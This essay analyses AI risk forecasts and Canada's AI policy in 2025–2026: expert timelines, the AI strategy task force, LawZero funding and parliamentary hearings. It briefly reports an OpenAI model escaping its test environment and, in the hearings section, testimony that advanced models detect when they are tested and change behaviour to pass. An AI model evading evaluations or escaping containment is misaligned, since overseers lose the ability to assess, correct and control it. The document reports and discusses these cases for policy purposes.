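At the March 2026 hearing, the Conservative MP Michael Guglielmin asked how far away AI was from being as smart as "our collective humanity". Bengio said that experts disagreed, with shorter estimates of two to three years and longer ones of 10 to 20. He added that on many tests of reasoning and planning, the trend would reach human level in about five years, and that the effects on jobs could come much sooner. Hinton had told Canadian senators a month earlier that most experts expected AI to become more intelligent than people within the next 20 years.

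Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, gave a US Senate subcommittee a more precise figure on 30 September. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent, which he called a personal guess. At those odds, reaching 2029 without automated AI research would not by itself prove him wrong.

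These dates refer to different events. The MP asked about AI as smart as humanity collectively, Bengio's trend concerned human-level scores on tests, and Kokotajlo's forecast was about AI doing AI research, which could speed up everything else. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them divided on whether and when this would happen. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2 per cent thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help, and another 21.4 per cent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. The total of 47.6 per cent is a share of respondents, so it is not directly comparable with Kokotajlo's 50 per cent, which is a probability.

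Question wording affects forecast dates even more than probabilities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. For the tasks question, asking for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent gave a date 17 years away (2040), while asking for the chance by a given year gave one 34 years away (2057). A witness could therefore accurately cite 2040, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey.

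### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. When Hinton appeared before the Senate Standing Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology on 26 February 2026, Senator Sharon Burey, a physician, mentioned the prediction and praised his "candour and foresight". Hinton told her that the prediction "didn't come to pass".

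He explained that health care is an elastic market, meaning people use more of it when it becomes easier to supply. If AI lets a radiologist read twice as many scans and hospitals order twice as many, they need as many radiologists as before. But he thought call centres would lose jobs on a massive scale.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Hinton had predicted that AI would outperform radiologists, and by his own account they now work with it. He also misjudged the demand for scans, on which a health economist would have been a better witness. His forecast about call centres similarly depends on how many more calls people would make if calls became cheap. If a government had taken the 2016 advice and closed training places, patients would now be short of radiologists.

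Researchers have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Mathematicians used AI to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Hinton's mistake is therefore a reason to doubt precise dates, but not to assume that AI will always develop more slowly than its researchers predict.

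### Gomez's objection

In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cited his post alongside Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which is not the same as everyone dying. On 16 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told a Montreal conference that such figures were not mathematical results but "your gut vibe check on what might be coming", and that presenting them to the public as concrete measurements was extremely misleading (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026).

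Cohere competes with the companies whose leaders were calling for a slowdown, but people without that interest agree with much of this. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, although he still thought 10 per cent was not unreasonable. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's November 2026 poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, in which three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, while others said that too little was known to give any figure.

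Gomez is right that nobody has measured these probabilities, but they may still contain information, because a guess about the near future can be checked against what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the events they call 70 per cent likely occur. The Forecasting Research Institute puts precise questions about AI to experts and experienced forecasters and scores their answers over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In 2025 a quarter of the institute's experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it no more than 30 per cent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

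The Brier score, a common method of scoring forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the institute counts the Riemann proof, a forecast of 81 per cent scores (1 − 0.81)² = 0.036 and one of 30 per cent scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The accuracy of the test forecasts makes these risk estimates harder to dismiss, but predicting test scores a year ahead is a different skill from predicting extinction, and nobody can build a record of predicting extinction. The superforecasters, who had the best records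 on other subjects, gave the lowest estimates of the risk.

Another reply is that governments routinely act on expert judgment about rare events. American nuclear regulators use structured expert judgment to estimate earthquake hazards at reactor sites. They have records of smaller earthquakes to start from, and AI researchers have nothing as good for a loss of control. But legislators do not always need an exact figure. Suppose a rule would halve the risk of a $100 billion loss. An expert who puts that risk at 4 per cent should value the rule at $2 billion, because it removes two percentage points, while one who puts it at 20 per cent should value the rule at $10 billion. Both should support the rule if it costs $1 billion, but they will disagree if it costs $5 billion. Disagreement about the probability matters most for expensive rules, and Gomez's objection is strongest for those.

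The precautionary principle depends even less on forecasts, since it requires only that serious harm be plausible. The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence that it is, because they show that concern extends well beyond a few famous scientists. But the principle does not determine how much precaution to take. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and a rule that delayed the technology might also delay its benefits.

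Gomez wanted policy to rest on the technology as it exists and on what people can foresee in the near future. That position also relies on a forecast that nothing much worse will arrive before legislators can respond. Grace points out that a decision to rush a technology or to regulate it depends on a guess about its effects. The reasons for a guess are more useful to an MP than the figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites research that divides experts into those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent they cannot. Asking witnesses which view they hold, and what evidence would change it, would explain much of the gap between estimates of 1 per cent and 50 per cent.

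### What a statute can do with a probability

Legislators can use a forecast to choose a trigger that officials can observe. If they accept Kokotajlo's view that automated AI research is the dangerous step, a bill could impose stricter duties once AI systems do more than a set share of a developer's research. Officials would find that share difficult to measure, but they would not have to agree on the odds of disaster. A law ordering developers to stop when the risk of catastrophe passes 10 per cent would not be sensible, because nobody could prove in court that the risk had passed that level.

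A probability can also support shifting the burden of proof. Before stopping a product, a regulator must normally show that it is dangerous. Bengio's 2024 proposal to Canadian MPs would have made developers demonstrate safety instead. Wide disagreement among experts is a reasonable argument for this, since the developer has most of the evidence that could narrow it. Deciding what the developer must prove is harder. American nuclear regulators have a benchmark of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and engineers can estimate that rate from the failure records of pumps and valves. If a law set a similar figure for AI, companies would have to submit the kind of guess that Gomez criticizes.

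Requiring a review of the law relies least on accurate forecasts. If Rick Perkins is right that Parliament takes five to ten years to return to a law, it would revisit one passed in early 2027 between 2032 and 2037, after Kokotajlo's date and the five years in Bengio's extrapolation. With a compulsory review every two years, members could tighten the rules if the short timelines proved right and relax them if AI fell short of predictions, as it did with Hinton's forecast about radiology.

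Each review could also ask experts for forecasts with and without a particular measure, which are more useful to legislators than a single probability of doom. The 272 experts who rated AI risks in 2025 made similar forecasts. They judged 18 risks more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic if nothing changed, but only five if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. The five included weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment and inequality, and the centralisation of power. The result will be known by 2030, and a committee could then see which of its advisers' forecasts had been close.

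## Scientists as advisers to the Canadian government, 2025 to 2026

Ministers control most Canadian bills, so scientists who want a law have good reason to advise ministers directly as well as testify. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in 2025, inherited two standing advisory bodies and appointed a task force.

### The Advisory Council and its safety group

The government created the Advisory Council on AI in 2019, and Bengio later co-chaired it. In February 2025 the government added a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group to the council, with Bengio as chair. By early 2026 the council's co-chairs were Diane Gutiw of CGI and Olivier Blais of Moov.AI, both technology consultancies, and Bengio was still a member.

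Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists ten members, including Elissa Strome, who testified alongside Bengio in 2024, and Deborah Raji, the auditing expert who attended Chuck Schumer's first forum. Other members include David Duvenaud, who led a team at Anthropic that evaluated models for misalignment, and Jeff Clune, who worked at OpenAI and advises Google DeepMind. The group advises the minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute on new research, emerging risks and the institute's priorities.

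The group meets every six to eight weeks. It is less independent than the International AI Safety Report. The industry department may direct the group's programme of work and must approve any report before publication. The department may publish meeting summaries but does not have to, so outsiders cannot easily compare the group's advice with the minister's actions.

### What the Canadian AI Safety Institute can do

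The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. Two other organisations carry out much of its research. The National Research Council works on projects that the government chooses, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funds university scientists through a programme directed by Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, who had both testified on Bill C-27. The AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department, which Régis had criticised for combining funding with policing, but the institute does no policing.

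The Canadian institute can test any model that the public can use, and other models if the developer agrees to share them. The government set it up without an Act of Parliament, and it has no power to demand a model, training records or the results of a company's own evaluations. When an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026, the institute had no legal right to know about it.

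### The AI Strategy Task Force

Solomon announced a 28-member task force in September 2025 to help him write a new national strategy. The Government of Canada (2025) assigned the members to themes such as research, investment, safety and security. Grouped by the affiliations in the official list and in BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*, they were:

| Affiliation | Members | Examples |
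|---|---|---|
| Companies and investment firms | 12 | Cohere, Coveo, Royal Bank of Canada, Inovia Capital |
| Business and start-up organisations | 3 | Council of Canadian Innovators, Build Canada |
| Universities | 8 | Alberta, British Columbia, McGill, Toronto, Waterloo |
| Non-profits and think tanks | 4 | LawZero, First Nations Technology Council |
| Trade unions | 1 | Canadian Union of Public Employees |

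More than half the members came from business. That October, about 160 academics, lawyers and civil society groups complained in an open letter of a rushed timetable, leading questions and the absence of human rights representatives. Some of them later ran a rival "people's consultation".

Four members covered safe AI and public trust: Joelle Pineau, an AI researcher who is Cohere's chief AI officer and a member of Bengio's safety group; Mary Wells, the dean of engineering at Waterloo; Taylor Owen, who runs a centre on media and democracy at McGill; and Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student. Their proposals mostly concerned harms that people already experience. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* proposed extending an online harms law to AI platforms. Adeyemi wanted bans on certain uses, such as real-time biometric surveillance, and Wells wanted "red lines" where a risk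 was severe and poorly understood.

Pineau proposed a classification limited to risks that people can see and measure and that cause material harm, according to *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026). This would give regulators something definite to enforce, but it would leave out most of what worries Bengio, such as people losing control of a future system.

Sam Ramadori, co-president of Bengio's non-profit LawZero, mainly made recommendations about industry and defence rather than rules on frontier AI. He wanted a coalition of middle powers to pool money, computing and research as an alternative to the United States and China, and a public fund to invest in AI with both civilian and military uses. The proposal closest to a frontier AI law came from Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency. She wanted companies running large or widely used models to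 meet minimum security terms, commission independent assessments and report serious incidents and near misses.

Others wanted no new law. Daniel Debow of Build Canada told Solomon not to revive the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and to apply existing laws to AI. Benjamin Bergen, then head of the Council of Canadian Innovators, thought it was too late for Ottawa to influence how companies develop the most advanced models and too early to regulate uses that might emerge. His first point is stronger against a Canadian law that governs development than against one that governs sales in Canada.

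### How the government read the replies

The public consultation ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent some 64,600 answers to 26 questions, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). Many respondents distrusted generative AI and asked for strict rules, independent audits and penalties. Respondents chose to take part, so their answers do not show how common these views are. Among the roughly 3,100 who gave their organisation's location, only 7.6 per cent were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of the country's population.

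The department used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes. Staff checked the results at several stages and required the system to categorize at least 90 per cent of answers correctly. At exactly 90 per cent, about 6,460 answers would be in the wrong category. Random mistakes on that scale would hardly alter the main themes, but consistently miscategorizing an unusual opinion could hide it. The department applied the same approach to the task force's 32 reports and copied some of the models' wording into its summary.

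### Geist's charge, and what the submissions show

Michael Geist, the Ottawa law professor who later advised MPs against reviving the old bill, accused the government of creating a false impression of agreement. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarize all 32 reports and compared the results with the official summary. He found that the government had softened the experts' warnings and hidden their disagreements, especially over regulation. He praised the experts' candour but was not convinced that the government wanted to hear it.

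Geist's method has the same weakness as the department's. Two AI summaries of one document will differ whenever their instructions do, and his test alone cannot show which is more faithful. But journalists also read the reports. Hemmadi found members divided over whether Canada needed any new rules. BetaKit, which had a reporter read all 348 pages, found agreement about Canada's problems but widely varying ideas for solving them. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the department, reached almost the same conclusion, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*.

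The official account of the reports on safety describes "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulatory frameworks. It mentions neither Debow's request for no new regulations nor Bergen's argument that Ottawa was too late. Geist was therefore right that the disagreement over regulation had disappeared from the account.

Some of his other complaints are only partly fair. He wrote that the government did not engage with the idea of buying from AI companies instead of giving them grants. The summary recommends that the government become an early customer, but omits the criticism of grants, such as the entrepreneur James Neufeld's complaint that they tie up talent in "zombie" companies.

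The evidence for a motive is weaker. The summary omitted Debow and Bergen's argument that Canada needed no AI law, which officials who opposed a law would have had reason to include. The omission would have made sense if audits, transparency and risk-based regulation had become key elements of the strategy, as Geist expected, but the strategy contained little regulation of that kind. A simpler explanation is that a system designed to find common themes will put a call for a regulator and a call for no regulator under the same heading.

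Solomon had defended the process to the House of Commons ethics committee on 5 February. He told MPs that AI had done in eight days an analysis that would have taken eight to ten months, that the AI summaries were "not determinative", and that he and his staff had personally read the task force's reports. He also pointed out that anyone could read the submissions online. This was the best part of his answer, since publication let Geist and the journalists check the summary. The law professor Scassa makes a similar point in the commentary *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* about the department's openness in naming its AI tools. The argument from speed is less persuasive, because Solomon had promised the strategy by the end of March and it appeared in June.

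### "AI for All"

On 4 June 2026 the government published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, subtitled "AI for All". Its main aim is to get more people and companies to use AI, including 60 per cent of businesses by 2034, up from 12 per cent. The strategy presents safety mostly as a way to earn the trust needed for wider use, and cites a finding that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

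The strategy includes $700 million to give smaller businesses access to computing power, a $500 million fund for growing technology companies, and $50 million to expand the AI Safety Institute, which would track emerging risks and evaluate models. On frontier AI, the government promises to "proactively work with" developers and international partners against cyber and national security threats. It does not commit to requiring evaluations, incident reports or published safety plans from developers.

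| Advice from the task force | What the strategy promises |
|---|---|
| Compulsory security terms and incident reports for large models (Bruce) | Cooperation with frontier AI companies |
| Bans on unacceptable uses (Adeyemi, Wells) | None among its safety measures |
| Online harms law extended to AI platforms, with a new regulator (Owen) | Online safety laws and safer chatbots, with no new regulator named |
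| Trust label for AI products (Blais) | Canada Trusted AI Certification |
| Support for national champions such as Cohere (Patrick Pichette of Inovia Capital) | $500 million fund that may buy stakes in Canadian firms |
| Coalition of middle powers (Ramadori) | Larger Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany began in February 2026 |

The government followed the advice on industry more closely than the advice on regulation. The strategy's legal promises concern privacy, children, deepfakes and elections. Legal 500 describes the approach as several targeted bills instead of one comprehensive AI law. Such bills can deal with a chatbot that harms a child, but the strategy's safety measures would not require developers to look for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model.

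There is a case for this choice. Canada has one company that builds its own foundation models, and some members of the task force had warned that broad rules would burden domestic firms while regulating technology Canada does not control. Bruce's proposal would avoid part of that problem because it would apply to companies running models in Canada, including foreign ones. It would also give the Safety Institute information it cannot now demand.

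### Public money for LawZero

Bengio started LawZero in June 2025 with US$30 million from private donors. Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict instead of pursuing goals. Such a system could estimate whether another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block it if the risk were too high. The estimates would have to be reliable even in unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet shown at the scale of a frontier model.

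Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that Canada signed a letter of intent to support LawZero in February 2026. The same month, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as an area for possible cooperation. On 16 September, Solomon announced that the two countries would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, CityNews reported. LawZero could get three times as much as Canada's Safety Institute, even if the institute's new $50 million is added to its original budget.

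Bengio chairs a group that advises the government on AI safety while his non-profit, LawZero, receives government money for AI safety. His colleague Ramadori sat on the task force that helped shape the strategy, which profiles LawZero as a leading safety institution. The safety group's rules tell members to avoid even apparent conflicts of interest and to step aside where necessary. The minutes must record when a member steps aside, but the rules do not require the department to publish the minutes.

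CityNews carried a Canadian Press report on the investment that quoted no critics. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who appeared on a panel with Solomon that day, directed his complaint about regulatory capture at Silicon Valley. Cohere has a similar conflict of interest. The government had already committed $240 million to Cohere for a data centre when it appointed Pineau and Pichette, whose firm had invested in Cohere, to the task force. Pichette then recommended naming Cohere a national champion.

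Bengio's record since February gives little sign that public funding has made him more reluctant to criticise ministers. He asked MPs for legislation in March and joined the scientists' call for an international body in October, a month after the $300 million announcement. Strict safety rules would also increase demand for what LawZero is building, but this is unlikely to explain his views, because he had been asking for such rules since 2023, before LawZero existed. LawZero's interest in such rules is still a reason for legislators to hear from safety researchers who expect a method other than LawZero's to work.

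One argument for public funding is that there are few other suitable funders. Companies have less reason to pay for safety research that their competitors can use. Private support can also create conflicts of interest. For example, LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia, which sells chips to frontier developers, had donated computing resources. A non-profit with public money can publish results that a company might prefer to keep secret. Canada also has few experts in this field who receive no federal support. Six of the ten members of Bengio's safety group hold research chairs under the federally funded national AI strategy, so a ban on advisers with public funding would exclude most of the group.

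It is harder to say whether one organisation should receive so much. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reported that LawZero had roughly 40 staff and planned to reach 100 within a year and eventually well over 300. Funding several approaches would reduce the damage if Scientist AI failed, although training large models is expensive and small grants might not pay for a fair test. Canada and Germany could release the money in stages, after reviewers with no ties to LawZero have judged its results.

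### The technology stability board

Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability board" in an interview with Bloomberg in mid-September. His model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. It monitors risks to the world's financial system and makes recommendations, but relies on national regulators to put them into effect.

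On 22 September, Solomon said the new board would evaluate AI models before release to check that they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He had discussed the idea with other G7 ministers that day. Bengio has recommended something similar since 2023. No test can yet prove that a model is aligned, but the board could agree on common tests, share findings about dangerous capabilities and collect reports of incidents.

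The board that Canada proposed would also need access to the models. Most leading developers are American, and President Trump told the United Nations on the day of Solomon's announcement that he opposed regulation. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has offered to work with Canada and Britain on evaluations and early warnings. The EU can already require some testing under its AI Act. Canada has no equivalent law, so it would have to ask companies to cooperate.

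Carney raised AI governance with President Xi Jinping on 17 November. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), the Canadian account of the meeting recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation but included no mechanism or timetable. The next day, at a summit in Shenzhen, Carney urged governments to coordinate their oversight of AI.

On 3 December, days after an apparent cyberattack on federal systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, Solomon told reporters that the board had become more urgent. When asked whether it would definitely be created, he said Canada was working with its allies (Global News, 2026). That day he also announced $2 million for the Safety Institute to study AI-enabled attacks and how to defend against them.

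## Canadian parliamentary hearings, 2025 to 2026

Five parliamentary committees studied AI while Solomon and his advisers worked on the national strategy and its first measures. Unlike the industry committee in 2023 and 2024, they had no AI bill to amend, so scientists could recommend whatever law they thought best but could not suggest corrections to a bill's wording.

In the House of Commons, the ethics committee adopted a motion in September 2025 to study the challenges of AI and how to regulate it. The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology began a study on 9 March 2026, and much of the questioning was about jobs and business. In the Senate, the Standing Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology had the widest mandate, covering data governance and sovereignty, ethics, privacy and safety, and the risks, benefits and social impact of AI. The human rights committee concentrated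 on economic security, vulnerable groups and the right to work, and the transport and communications committee also studied AI.

Several witnesses testified before more than one committee. Bengio gave senators and MPs nearly the same opening statement 11 days apart. Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked him whether the House should have one committee devoted to AI. Bengio liked the idea but thought other committees would still need to study particular subjects, since disinformation, children's psychology and malfunctioning systems require different experts.

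### Hinton's lesson on language models

Hinton appeared before the Senate social affairs committee on 26 February 2026. He covered the dangers of AI in about two minutes and spent the rest of his ten-minute statement explaining how a language model works, because he imagined many senators did not know.

He said early AI researchers thought that understanding a sentence meant translating it into a logical notation and applying rules to it. A rival school based its approach on the brain and treated a word's meaning as a large set of features. The word "cat" activates features for having whiskers, being a pet and being a predator. A language model turns each word in the text so far into thousands of such features, uses interactions between the features of different words to predict the features of the next word, and then predicts the word itself.

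Hinton compared words to Lego blocks that can change shape. Each block has hands and gloves, and understanding a sentence means adjusting all the blocks until the hands fit the gloves. He believes that human brains solve the same problem, and therefore that a language model understands a sentence the way a person does.

Hinton's warning depends partly on his claim that chatbots understand what they write, because people who think a chatbot only strings together common phrases are unlikely to worry that its successors will outwit them. He acknowledged that some researchers disagree, but the senators heard only his side. Senator Paulette Senior said she had followed perhaps half of his explanation, and the senators asked him about jobs, data and regulation. The explanation also had little bearing on the law he wanted, since a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide is dangerous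 whether or not it understands what it is writing.

He told the senators that nobody knows how to solve the existential threat. Governments know how to stop climate change, he said, but AI researchers do not yet know whether people can live safely with something more intelligent than themselves. He guessed that at most 1 per cent of AI researchers were working on the problem and asked for much more public funding. Although he had signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, he did not think anyone could slow AI down in general, because it has so many good uses in medicine, education and industry.

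### When a model recognises a test

Hinton most often asked for a law that would require companies to test a chatbot thoroughly before releasing it in Canada, and to publish the tests and results. Senator Chantal Petitclerc asked what exactly testers could measure. Hinton suggested checking whether a chatbot encourages children to kill themselves, and how easily someone can trick it into explaining how to make a bomb. He thought bias was easier to measure in a machine than in a person, because people behave better when they know someone is testing them. He called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests. With a model, testers can freeze the weights, the numbers it learned in training, and examine it for as long as they like.

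Two weeks later Bengio told the same Senate committee that the most advanced models appeared to detect when someone was testing them, and then changed their behaviour to pass. Several companies had reported this in the previous few months. He concluded that developers' current methods of reducing the danger were unreliable.

Both men can be right about different tests, because Hinton's method works better for measuring bias than for detecting deception. Freezing a model stops it from learning between questions, so testers can submit the same job application thousands of times, changing only the applicant's name. But a frozen model still processes each question and may detect that one looks artificial.

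David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal who says he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, was more pessimistic. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics at its meeting 25 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. He did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. Deborah Raji, testifying after Hinton, told senators that methods were weak even for the suicide risk that Hinton had put first, and asked for more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

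The weakness of the tests affects how strict a law can be. Bengio told senators that companies unable to give strong scientific assurances about their systems should not be allowed to deploy them. If Krueger is right, no developer of a superintelligent system could give that assurance, so the rule would amount to a ban on deploying one. That would be consistent with the international pause Krueger wants.

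Speaking to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 23 March, Bengio described a narrower duty. Companies would have to show that their systems would not cause harms "that scientists can anticipate", but could choose how. This is easier to enforce, because a court could ask what experts knew at the time. Bengio also said that the laws of California, New York and the European Union followed this template. That overstates California's law, SB 53, which does not require developers to prove anything to a regulator before release.

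Ali Dehghantanha, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity at the University of Guelph, told the same committee that checks before release were not enough. He wanted software to monitor AI systems in operation and intervene when they fail or someone misuses them, as security teams already do with computer networks. Such monitoring might catch behaviour that a model hides during tests, though sometimes only after that behaviour has harmed someone.

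### Extinction, lost jobs and present harms

Krueger told MPs that Canada and every other country should make slowing or pausing AI development their first foreign policy priority. He said one way to enforce a pause would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which is conceivable because so few companies are in the supply chain. He did not explain how Canada could persuade the countries that own the factories.

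Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who testified beside him, made proposals closer to what Parliament could enact. Aguirre wanted Canada to support "tool AI", systems designed for a particular purpose such as detecting cancer, and to enact the conditional ban on superintelligence from the October 2025 statement, which his institute had launched. He also suggested a liability rule under which users would be responsible for systems they meaningfully control, and developers and deployers would share responsibility for systems that nobody adequately controls. Courts would still have to decide what counts as meaningful control, but they make similar judgments about defective machines.

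Tegmark said that Canada regulated AI less than sandwiches, because a health inspector who found rats in a café could stop the owner from selling lunch but not from selling an AI girlfriend for 12-year-olds. This exaggerates, since criminal, privacy and consumer law already apply to AI products, but he was right that nobody has to approve a chatbot before children use it. He proposed short clinical trials like those for medicines. Such trials could measure whether AI companions make young users more suicidal, but not how often a model would help a terrorist.

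At the ethics committee's meeting on 26 January, Conservative MP Michael Barrett asked Wyatt Tessari L'Allié which evidence-based risks justified urgent federal action. Tessari L'Allié cited suicides linked to chatbots, scams and cyberattacks. He conceded that these harms alone did not justify mobilising the whole government, but said they mattered as early signs of what more capable systems would do. Barrett replied that Parliament might have to deal with the present harms first. The exchange was useful because it distinguished the evidence of present harms from the forecast about more capable systems.

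At the Senate, David Duvenaud was most concerned about what would happen if AI worked well. Governments now invest in their citizens partly because they need their labour and taxes. If machines do every job more cheaply, Duvenaud argued, a government will gain more from data centres and power plants than from schools, and citizens will lose their bargaining power. Competition would push countries in this direction even if everyone involved would prefer otherwise. He acknowledged that similar predictions about earlier technologies had been wrong, but he expected a different result this time because AI could also do the new jobs it creates.

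Raji, on the same panel, described failures of AI, including incorrect translations in immigration and health care and software that wrongly denied people housing and medical benefits. When a senator asked about such cases, Duvenaud agreed that current systems make mistakes but expected researchers to fix them. Raji said that they were talking about different time scales. She wanted AI companies to disclose how people use their products so that researchers could study the economic effects. Tessari L'Allié objected that such data show only what current AI can do, and that the government also needed to plan for different scenarios.

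Duvenaud told senators that he was not a social scientist and that most of his colleagues in the social sciences did not accept his prediction. Bengio told MPs that economists who expect AI capabilities to level off soon think the effect on jobs will be small, while those who expect progress to continue think change will come too fast for societies to adapt. If so, the economic forecasts depend largely on a technical forecast of AI progress, and a committee that hears only from economists will miss the main point in dispute.

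### Would American companies leave?

Members of both chambers asked whether a country of Canada's size could regulate companies based elsewhere. Tegmark predicted that American companies would threaten to leave and then stay, as OpenAI did after complaining about the EU's AI Act. Bengio, however, told senators that companies might withhold their products if Canada passed strong laws alone, which would hurt the economy and still leave Canadians exposed to foreign scammers using the same tools. He thought that about a dozen similar countries acting together could influence the companies.

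The European example supports Bengio more than Tegmark, because the EU has about 450 million people and Canada about 41 million. Hinton argued, much as Bengio did, that companies want to sell the same chatbot everywhere, so if Europe, Canada and South Korea all required tests, Americans might get tested chatbots too.

Bengio's list of possible partners included the European countries, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, Brazil and eventually India. He wanted them to develop AI together as well as regulate it. If half of Canada's economy came to depend on AI from two countries, he said, it would be like depending on two countries for oil. Bengio has an interest in joint development, since his non-profit LawZero would be a natural recipient of funding for it, but it is still reasonable to want suppliers in more than two countries.

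Hinton expected governments to cooperate only where their interests coincide. No government wants terrorists to make new viruses or AI to take over, so he thought even the United States and China could work together on those dangers. He thought they would only pretend to cooperate on cyberattacks and election interference, because they do both to each other.

Liberal MP Dominique O'Rourke asked Bengio how Parliament could act within five years, avoid rushing into regulation and still find time for international agreements. Bengio suggested starting with a few democracies. He said governments needed to move faster and had shown they could during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but he did not know how to make them. Tessari L'Allié told senators that they needed to act on safety at the speed of Bill C-5, a law on major projects that Parliament passed within weeks in 2025.

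### Geist's case for privacy and transparency first

Michael Geist warned the industry committee that pressure to act quickly could produce a haphazard set of laws that did more harm than good. His first priority was modern privacy legislation, because almost everyone agrees that the current law is out of date and AI systems depend on personal data. His second was an AI transparency act, which would require companies to publish their policies, such as when they ban users or report them to the police. Companies would also have to disclose which works they trained on and what requests they had received from governments and police about users or content.

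Geist's example was the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in early 2026. OpenAI had known about the shooter's account but had not alerted the police. Geist said that a minister should not need a meeting with executives to learn a company's policy on such cases. The government had relied on a meeting of that kind. In The Progressives' *Question Period*, Pierre Moreau, the government's representative in the Senate, told Senator Katherine Hay that four ministers had met OpenAI officials and demanded a direct contact between the company and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, as well as protocols to direct people in distress to local services.

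Hinton, who used to work at Google, told senators that OpenAI's decision was harder than the media suggested. He guessed that thousands or tens of thousands of other users looked just as alarming. Geist's act would not solve that problem, but it would let legislators and experts see where each company drew the line and debate whether it was in the right place.

Geist and Bengio agree about more than their testimony might suggest, since Bengio called transparency the most necessary form of regulation. But Bengio wants companies to disclose their assessments of dangerous capabilities, which Geist did not include in his proposed act. A company could comply with Geist's proposal without ever testing whether its model can help someone make a weapon. His order of priorities makes sense for harms that existing law recognises, such as misuse of personal data, but it postpones action on the risks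 that most of the scientists came to discuss.

Geist also opposed adding chatbots to online harms legislation. The previous online harms bill exempted private messages and did not require services to monitor what users wrote. A conversation with a chatbot resembles a private message, so he thought extending the law to chatbots would mean removing those protections.

### Questions that scientists could and could not answer

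Two days before his Senate appearance, Hinton said on CBC Radio that people risked extinction unless AI developed maternal instincts. He meant that developers should build systems that care about people as a mother cares about her child. At the hearing, Senator Hay asked him how the government could legislate that. Hinton answered that nobody knew whether it was possible, then talked about research funding and chatbot tests.

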